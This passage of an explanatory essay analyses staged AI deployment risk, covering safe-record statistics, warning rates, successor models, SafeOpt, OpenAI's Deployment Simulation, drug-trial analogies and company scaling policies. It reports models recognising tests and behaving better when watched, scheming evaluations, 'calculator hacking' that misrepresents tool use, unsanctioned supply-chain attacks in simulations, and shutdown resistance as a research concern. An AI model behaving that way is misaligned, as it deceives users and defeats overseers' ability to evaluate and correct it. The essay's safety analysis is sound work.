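Evidence from a safe stage runs out faster when use jumps between stages than when it grows steadily. In the earlier example, a developer moves from 200 security teams to 50,000 programmers. If the first stage lasts two weeks and each team uses the model as much as ten programmers would, it gives 4,000 programmer-weeks of safe use. With k = 5, that supports another 20,000. The programmers would use those up in less than three days, and the developer would then be relying on other evidence.

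### What the record leaves out

A fault could be too rare to have appeared in the safe record, however long that record is. Over an unlimited future, the worst case for R is therefore still P, as it was on the first day. If P is 0.9, the risk over the system's whole life can be as high as 10%, even after years of safe operation. The method allows confidence about the next period, but the worst-case lifetime risk falls only if the system's life is limited or other evidence raises P.

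The record doesn't help justify the first stage either, because there isn't one yet. In the example with one, three and nine cars, the analysts gave the design an 80% chance of being good enough, so the first car's first month could carry a risk of up to 20%. Each later month has a limit of 10%, given that the earlier ones were safe. These limits can add up to more than 20% because each assumes the worst fault for its month, and no single fault is the worst for every month. The true total can't exceed 20%, apart from the small risk that the approximation ignores, because a car without the fault never fails. The prior probability of a fault, 1 − P, therefore limits the total risk. A developer with a risk budget of 1% would need P to be at least 99% before the first stage, or some other way of catching the fault.

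So a great deal depends on P, and experts have often been too optimistic about it. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both came from expensive programmes with extensive checks. British nuclear regulators ask for such judgements to be supported both by evidence that the developers did excellent work and by independent measures that include statistical testing. Western aviation regulators accept good development practice for software without a statistical demonstration, because nobody can run the test long enough.

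Bishop and colleagues find it plausible that a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes a factory vehicle when an obstacle is too close, has no dangerous faults, but not that a car driving itself through city traffic has none. For complex systems they suggest a weaker starting assumption, a probability that the failure rate is below some small number. But if that number is one in a thousand, the method will still use a failure rate of one in a thousand after a billion safe runs, unless other evidence supports a lower one.

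Showing that an AI model lacks the knowledge or skill needed for a catastrophe such as a biological attack could justify a high P. This argument is more promising than claiming that the model has no faults, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same from one stage to the next.

The conditions of use also have to stay the same. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to treating every mile alike, because accidents are more likely on some roads and in some weather than others. Popov's model tracks each set of conditions separately, and how often each occurs. In some of its artificial examples, the predicted risk rises after a period with no accidents, while the simpler methods, including the conservative one, give more optimistic predictions.

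Suppose that analysts expect a tenth of all miles to be difficult, and that an accident is 100 times as likely on a difficult mile as on an easy one. Test cars then drive without an accident, but half the miles are difficult. If the risk for each type of mile is unchanged, the average risk per mile is almost five times what the analysts had assumed. The safe driving should lower their estimates for each type of mile, but perhaps not enough to offset that increase, so their estimate of the average risk could still rise.

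Waymo acknowledged in the spring that the cities it then served had no appreciable snowfall. In July it announced that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver. Its record in those cities can't show how the cars will handle a snowy street in Denver, however many snow-free miles they have driven. Waymo doesn't rely on the record alone for such decisions. It says it prepares a safety case before it releases a new version. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

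Public AI models pose a further difficulty because some users look for failures. The statistics treat each use as a random draw from the same pool, but an attacker tries one approach after another until something works, then repeats it and may tell others. A million ordinary conversations without harm put a limit on the failure rate in such conversations, but they are little help in predicting what a determined attacker would find in a week.

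### When catastrophe is the only signal

Even if every assumption holds, a series of safe stages may leave the total risk unchanged. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of two equal stages. The first stage then has a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it ends safely, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to 11.1%, so the second stage has a risk of about 5.6%.

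The developer can truthfully report that the evidence has nearly halved the risk, from 10% in the first stage to 5.6% in the second. But the total risk for both stages, seen from the start, is 10% plus 90% of 5.6%, or 15%. The total would be the same if the developer skipped the gate and released the system for both periods at once. The system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous system has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe over that much use, which gives 15%.

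Splitting the same use into stages did not change the total risk, because the developer always continued after a safe stage and would have stopped only after a catastrophe had happened. Under these conditions, the developer can lower the total risk only by allowing less use or by changing something between stages, such as by adding safeguards. The 5.6% is still the right figure for deciding whether to continue, but the developer had to take the first stage's 10% risk to get it.

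### How warnings change the total

Staging can lower the total risk when a dangerous system tends to produce warnings before a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of danger is still 20%, and a dangerous system produces ten warnings for every catastrophe, in random order. The first event is then a catastrophe one time in eleven. If the developer stops for good at the first warning, the total risk is 20% × 1/11, or about 1.8%, however long the programme would otherwise have continued.

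This depends on the developer acting on warnings. If people dismiss nine warnings in ten, a dangerous system produces only one heeded warning per catastrophe. The two are then equally likely to come first, and the total probability of catastrophe rises to 10%. The general formula for this probability is D/(1 + hw), where D is the probability that the system is dangerous, w is the number of warnings per catastrophe and h is the share of warnings that lead the developer to stop.

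| Warnings per catastrophe | Developer stops at every warning | At half of them | At one in ten | At none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.3% | 18.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 20% |

A developer who starts from a 20% chance of danger and has a total risk budget of 1% needs at least 19 warnings per catastrophe and must stop at every one. With 190 warnings per catastrophe, the developer could miss nine in ten and still stay within the budget. Dismissing warnings therefore has the same effect as getting fewer of them. Developers dismiss warnings mostly because of how organisations and markets work, which this calculation does not cover.

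Developers usually try to fix the problem and carry on rather than stop for good, and a failed repair counts the same as a dismissed warning. If half the repairs leave the danger unchanged, the total with ten warnings per catastrophe is 3.3%, the same as if the developer had ignored every second warning. Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate go up and down without a clear trend instead of steadily reducing it. Their strict calculation removes all confidence after any accident, since a system with no dangerous fault could not have had one. They consider this reasonable for early operation, because if a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong alarm.

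With a small stage, less harm is likely while the developer is working out how to respond to a warning. A product released to everyone at once also produces warnings and can also be withdrawn, but more people are using it in the meantime. Suppose that a dangerous model causes an average of one catastrophe and ten warnings per million user-weeks, and that the developer takes two weeks to investigate a warning before withdrawing the model. The chance of a catastrophe during those two weeks is almost 10% with 50,000 users and 0.04% with 200.

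With only 200 users, the first warning would take about ten years to arrive on average. With 50,000 it would take two weeks. A stage of 5,000 users is a compromise that would produce a warning about every 20 weeks, with a risk of catastrophe of about 1% during the investigation. If the stages are too small, the developer may see nothing and then expand into the danger, while if they are too large, the catastrophe may happen before the first warning has been investigated. Tests and simulated attacks help with both problems because they produce warnings without waiting for ordinary users.

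### Learning from the absence of warnings

The absence of warnings is also useful evidence. If analysts know that a dangerous system gives ten warnings per catastrophe, then after n uses without a warning they can be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is below about 0.3/n. If they knew only that no catastrophe had occurred, the bound would be about 3/n.

Traffic safety researchers study injuries instead of waiting for deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, a distance over which average drivers would cause about one death. In one crash, an SUV tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet.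 Two passengers complained of back pain. With slightly worse luck they would have died, but investigators can learn much the same from the crash either way.

Smaller events are useful evidence about a large one only if the connection between them is known. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. A fall in disengagements doesn't establish how often the remaining faults kill people, even if dangerous faults are also becoming rarer. Waymo explains that it counts serious injuries and deaths together because a technology might cause very few serious injuries and still cause deaths, so anyone who counted only the injuries would think it much safer than it is.

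### Engine shutdowns and longer routes

In airline regulation, safety at one stage is clearly connected to the risk of the next. Under the extended operations rules, known as ETOPS, regulators limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport where it could land with one engine out. They allow longer routes for aircraft whose engines have proved reliable in service, and an important measure of reliability is how often an engine shuts down in flight. A single shutdown is a warning because the aircraft can still fly on the other engine, whereas losing both far from land could be catastrophic.

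The arithmetic shows why a good record can justify a longer route. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours, independently of the other, and that after a shutdown the aircraft needs up to three hours to reach an airport. The chance that the second engine also stops in those three hours is 3 in 50,000, so there are almost 17,000 single shutdowns for every double one. Regulators can therefore measure the shutdown rate accurately across many aircraft long before they expect a double shutdown.

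The risk of losing both engines is proportional to the flying time to the nearest airport and to the square of the engine shutdown rate. If the shutdown rate halves, the risk falls to a quarter. Regulators could then triple the permitted flying time, and the risk would still be only three quarters of what it was originally. In this example, the longer route uses up only part of a measured improvement in reliability, so the accepted risk doesn't rise from one stage to the next.

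The calculation fails if the same cause can stop both engines. Contaminated fuel could do this, as could a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines. If one shutdown in a thousand has such a shared cause, the number of warnings per catastrophe drops from almost 17,000 to fewer than 1,000. Better engines wouldn't prevent contaminated fuel from stopping both, so a falling shutdown rate would misrepresent the total risk. A scheme like this needs separate rules against shared causes, such as requiring different mechanics to work on the two engines.

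AI developers seldom know the steps from a warning to a catastrophe this well. If a model helps a user write crude malware, that may be an early sign of a much greater danger, or it may be close to the most the model can do. Some dangers might give no warning. A model that behaved well while people watched it closely, and badly once they trusted it, would have a clean record until it had the opportunity to do serious harm.

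A developer would therefore have to defend the assumption of ten warnings per catastrophe, and a record without catastrophes cannot confirm it. If there is really only one warning per catastrophe, a developer who expected a total risk of 1.8% is running a risk of 10%, even after responding to every warning.

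## When the next system is not the one that was tested

The confidence horizon assumes that the same system keeps doing the same job. AI developers often replace a system just as its record becomes long enough to be useful, and they then need to know how much of that record applies to its successor.

### What has to stay the same

A safe record carries over in full only if the system, its users, its tools and its environment all stay the same. The system includes the model and the safeguards and instructions around it. The tools might be a web browser or a command line. The environment is everything the system deals with, from other companies' software to people trying to attack it.

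A more capable model changes most of the conditions of its deployment, even if the developer tries to keep them the same. People bring it harder tasks, and a model that can break into networks attracts people who want to do that. Customers give a more reliable agent more access and check its work less often. The same tool also becomes more dangerous, since a skilled programmer model could use a command line to take over the machine, while one that can barely program could do little harm with it.

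The system can also change while its name stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, and the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain that difference. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

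### Arguing that the new system is no worse

Engineers in other fields often argue that a replacement is at least as safe as the system it replaces. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer can get simplified approval for a new medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much confidence such an argument justifies. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that an old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least 89%, and if they are, the new system also fails at most once in 1,000 uses. There is up to an 11% chance that at least one belief is false, and the assessor, who has no information about that case, must allow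 for a new system that always fails. The worst-case chance of failure on the next use is therefore about 11.1%.

Testing the new system improves this figure quickly, because a system that always fails would fail the first test. The table shows the worst-case chance of failure after a given number of failure-free tests, for three levels of confidence that the new system is no worse.

| Tests passed by the new system | 90% confident | 99% confident | Certain |
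|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.513% | 0.171% | 0.135% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

As with a single system, the figure never falls below the starting assumption, here 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs reason to think that the old system is much better than that. If there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, 10,000 safe tests lower the worst case for the new system to 0.0037%.

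For catastrophes, this floor is a serious obstacle, because the old system would need 1,000 safe stages before its record alone could support a limit of 0.3% per stage.

Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one will still be too optimistic if they start from the old system's estimated failure rates and update them as the new one passes tests. In one of their examples, after 100,000 safe tests, this method gives about 0.9 failures per 100,000 uses, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 2.6. The new system might have improved only from very unreliable to moderately unreliable, which would make it more likely to pass the tests without making it reliable.

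Developers need a reason to be confident that a new system is no worse than the one that was tested. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a programmer who fixes a bug is more likely to improve the software than to damage it, so 50% confidence would be cautious. Adding a safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system could justify much more. But they knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on this confidence in practice. The same mathematics applies to an unchanged system in a new environment, if people believe that the environment is no more demanding. Engineers wrongly believed this when they reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, a navigation device, on Ariane 5.

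Later research has refined the calculations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with tests whose results may be linked, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. But someone still has to argue that the new system is no worse than the one that was tested.

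For a stronger AI model, that is hard to do. A bug fix leaves a system doing the same job with fewer failures, but a stronger model can do more jobs, and some of its new abilities are themselves dangerous. It may also be safer in one way and more dangerous in another. In tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions), OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

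The new model could pose more risk even though it refuses more requests. About a fifth as many get through as before (8.5% compared with 41%), but the risk has still gone up if each of those is more than five times as likely to lead to serious harm because the new model is a better hacker.

### How fast risk can rise

A developer who can't show that a new system is no worse might still show that it is only a little worse. Computer scientists use this idea when a program has to tune a machine by trial and error without trying a dangerous setting. A well-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015.

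SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe and needs a limit, called a Lipschitz condition, on how fast safety can change from one setting to the next. The algorithm measures safety at a known safe setting, allows for measurement error, and works out which other settings must also be safe. It then tries a setting in this larger safe region and measures again. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that the region stops growing when the Lipschitz condition allows no more settings to be added.

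In terms of risk, the rule is that a new setting is acceptable if

u + L × d ≤ limit

where u is the upper estimate of the risk at a setting already tested, d is the distance to the new setting, and L is the most that risk can rise per unit of distance.

Suppose a developer has a risk limit of 1% per stage and an upper estimate of 0.4% at the current scale, and knows that the risk rises by at most 0.3 percentage points each time the number of users doubles. Two doublings could bring the risk to 0.4% + 2 × 0.3% = 1%, so the next stage can have at most four times as many users. If the evidence from that stage gives an upper estimate of 0.7%, the developer can double the number of users once more. If the upper estimate is 1%, the developer has to stop expanding. This rule limits the risk of each stage, but the developer must also keep the total risk across stages within the programme's risk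 budget.

The result depends on an accurate value for L. If the risk could really rise by 0.6 points per doubling, the stage with four times as many users could carry a risk of 1.6%. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists a known L among the algorithm's assumptions, and *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) warns that L may be difficult to estimate accurately in real applications. Choosing a very cautious value doesn't solve the problem. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), the worst-case value is typically so large that it prevents the safe region from growing.

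Some popular versions of SafeOpt drop the fixed limit and use a statistical model to predict safety at untested settings from nearby measurements. The statistical model still relies on an assumption about smoothness, which can be wrong.

AI developers have two further difficulties. First, SafeOpt measures safety at each setting it tries, but a stage that ends without catastrophe gives no direct measurement of how close the catastrophe was. Second, there is no agreed unit for the distance between two models, whereas a doubling of users is easy to define. A new model might cost only slightly more to train than its predecessor and yet be able to do something its predecessor could not do at all.

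### A sudden gain in hacking ability

In December 2026, AISI published a result that shows how abruptly a dangerous ability can appear. It had tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The network had stronger security than an earlier range, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, after an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth.

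The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't measure the risk from the public versions. But it is strong evidence of a jump in ability, since 12 successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

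A developer who wanted to use Sol's failures as evidence about Astra would have had to allow for a rise of more than 70 percentage points from one model to the next. With an allowance that large, a rule like SafeOpt's would hardly ever allow a new model.

Other tests of Sol and GPT-6 Astra show a more gradual rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

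A steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden rise in success when an attack has many steps and all of them have to work. If an attack has 32 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in about 19%, and at 99% in about 72%.

AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on its earlier company-network range, while Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. A developer who tracks how many steps models complete may therefore see a dangerous ability coming, but can't read the risk directly from the average, because an attacker usually gains much more from a finished break-in than from half of one.

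Forecasts of the trend have also been too low. AISI estimates the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the later projection too. A smoothness rule must be based on the fastest possible rise, and a developer who uses a past trend instead will exceed the limit whenever progress speeds up.

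### Tests that models recognise

Testing the new model directly removes the need to rely on evidence from the old one. But the tests have to resemble real use, and many models can distinguish tests from real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports an experiment at OpenAI in which GPT-5.2 was asked whether records of its own earlier work came from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records from several standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

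A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one during a task, or behave differently if it does. The study therefore also examined the reasoning that the model wrote while it worked. In tests for scheming, where a model might secretly pursue its own goals, 26.8% of cases included explicit reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Another automated monitor judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated real use.

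If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a long series of good results may be very weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model would misbehave only when it thought nobody was testing it, and that it recognised 99% of tests. Of 1,000 tests, only about ten could reveal the misbehaviour. By the rule of three, ten clean tests support an upper limit of about 30% on the rate of misbehaviour in real use, while a developer who counted all 1,000 would put the limit at 0.3%. More capable models are likely to recognise more tests, so the same test suite could become less informative with each new model, even as scores improve.

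### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI addresses this problem by testing a new model on conversations people have already had with an older one. It announced the method, Deployment Simulation, on 16 June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*.

Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they remove identifying information. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. They use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and a grading model to count the known kinds. They use these counts to forecast how often the known kinds would occur after release. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to check how accurate the forecasts were.

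Williams and colleagues tried this on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. In 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they could compare the simulation with an older method that uses prompts known to have caused trouble before. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the older method did so in 7. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

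A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, did surprisingly well. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer for 8 of 11 kinds. So an old model's record can be a good guide to a similar successor, and the simulation helps most when the successor differs.

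The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer that had allowed a threefold safety margin would have ended up with a rate seven times its limit. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real conditions. Williams and colleagues calculate that without such differences, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

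Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate, because a developer can't safely let an untested model change live systems. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it copies of the code, records of past responses and read-only access to network services. They then used a judging model to tell real work from simulated work. The judge picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had these aids, which is close to guessing, and 11.6% of the time when it didn't.

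The method is much less useful for catastrophes. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. The old conversations also come from people who used a weaker model, so they contain few of the requests people will make once a stronger one is available. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are no evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

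Outsiders can't easily check the forecasts either, because they generally have no access to private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. When the researchers used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough to help an outside auditor with common kinds of misbehaviour.

### The drug that was safe in monkeys

Drug developers have long had to rely on evidence from animals before starting trials in humans. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth of that. Within minutes they had a violent immune reaction, and all six went into intensive care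 with multiple organ failure (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). They survived, but *Living in LALA land* notes that some had permanent injuries.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why testing the drug on monkeys did not reveal the danger. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* describes one explanation, that the drug activated a type of human immune cell through a receptor called CD28, which the same type of cell in those monkeys lacks. Dividing the dose by 500 would have protected the men if they had been up to 500 times as sensitive as monkeys to the same effect, but it could not be relied on to protect them from an effect that did not occur in monkeys.

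The trial also had no safety check between one volunteer and the next. Staff gave the infusions in quick succession, and Attarwala reports that the first man was already showing symptoms when the sixth received the drug.

European regulators issued a guideline on first trials of drugs in humans in 2007. They revised it in 2017, after a French trial killed one volunteer and seriously injured five others, as VBB's *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017) explains. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), developers should estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, using human cells and tissue where feasible. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose that developers expect to work. One person should receive the active drug first, and staff should review that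 person's results before treating the rest of the group.

The guideline also covers how fast the dose may rise. Developers should take smaller steps where harm increases steeply with the dose or where they are unsure how steeply it increases, which is the same reasoning as in SafeOpt. They should also consider how reliably doctors can notice a problem before it becomes serious or irreversible. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused, and staff may not repeat a dose that triggered a rule against going higher.

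An AI developer who followed these rules would base the size of a new model's first stage on tests of that model, even if its predecessor had a long safe record. The developer would start with a few users, wait for the results before adding others, and take smaller steps when models' abilities were rising quickly. TGN1412 later returned to human trials at a much lower dose, after researchers developed a better test on human cells, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*.

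Small first doses help less when the harm takes time to appear. Before a 1993 trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, animals had tolerated doses a hundred times the human dose. Attarwala recounts that 43 patients had then taken the drug for two or four weeks and showed no sign of liver damage when first examined. In the longer 1993 trial, the first case of liver failure came in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients became severely ill, and five of them died.

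## Company scaling policies as gates between stages

Before the first dose in a drug trial, researchers set out in a protocol what would stop them from giving the next one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of similar rules for AI developers in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted the first scaling policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies.

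### The parts of a gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes each part of such a gate for harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical skill, cybersecurity skill, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, *High* for models that significantly increase an existing danger and *Critical* for models that create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one might find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

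Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. Scores above a preset level suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials, or decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

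If the model is rated High, the staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and report how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons, with some redactions. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

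The standard for passing this gate is its least definite part. "Sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, so two members of the group could agree that a release carries a 0.5% risk and still disagree about whether it should go ahead. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, is positive about the kinds of safeguards against misuse but describes the required level of assurance as very unclear.

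The framework also leaves some dangers without a threshold. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure and for which it has a plausible account of how the harm would happen. It still lists a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, or to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown, as a subject for research.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, has a similar structure. The third version, published in September 2025, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google sets alert thresholds below these levels so that tests give warning before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, staff prepare a safety case for its release, and a company governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The third version extended this review to large internal deployments of models that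 could greatly accelerate AI research.

### Testing before the danger arrives

A model can become dangerous between two tests, so the first policies scheduled tests by growth in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's 2023 promise to test its models at every doubling. Anthropic chose every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase.

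Anthropic also added a buffer. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need at least six times its current effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. If a test gave no warning, Anthropic could train the model with up to four times the effective compute before the next test and still have a 1.5-fold margin. This follows the same reasoning as SafeOpt, with distance measured in effective compute and an assumed limit on how fast danger can rise with it.

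The assumption soon proved hard to support. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy changes that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, which it thought posed minimal risk because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. When abilities jump, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and GPT-6 Astra's successes on AISI's hardest range, a new model can overshoot such a buffer.

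The same review found that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That reason is sensible, but the faster models improve, the more a longer interval lets their abilities grow between tests. If the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six.

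Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff test a model before deployment. They also test a checkpoint during development if their forecasts suggest that the model could already pose a severe risk. The framework does not set a fixed interval of effective compute between tests.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

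People disagreed from the start about what such a policy was. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in October 2023 that good scaling policies were "pauses done right". He said a company can agree to a conditional pause more easily than to an immediate one, because it has to stop only if tests reveal a danger it can't handle. The policy also sets out the conditions for resuming. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, replied that the policies were risk management done wrong. He argued that companies in other industries first state how much risk is acceptable and then show that they stay below that level, whereas Anthropic had defined its thresholds loosely and had not estimated the probability of harm.

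Hubinger's argument is about when a developer should stop, while Campos's is about how much risk it takes when it continues. A conditional pause could work as promised and still leave the total risk unbounded if every stage that passed carried a 1% risk.

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 rules to a release in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Eight days earlier, on 14 May, version 2.2 of the policy had narrowed the security standard by removing sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a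 state. Anthropic called the revision minor. But a developer that can change a standard shortly before having to meet it has a weaker gate than one that can't, even if the change is reasonable.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with one that dropped the promise to pause. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

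Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The results of a large laboratory trial it supported were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Second, governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped when models reached the thresholds. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called it "currently not possible" to protect a model's weights from the most capable state attackers.

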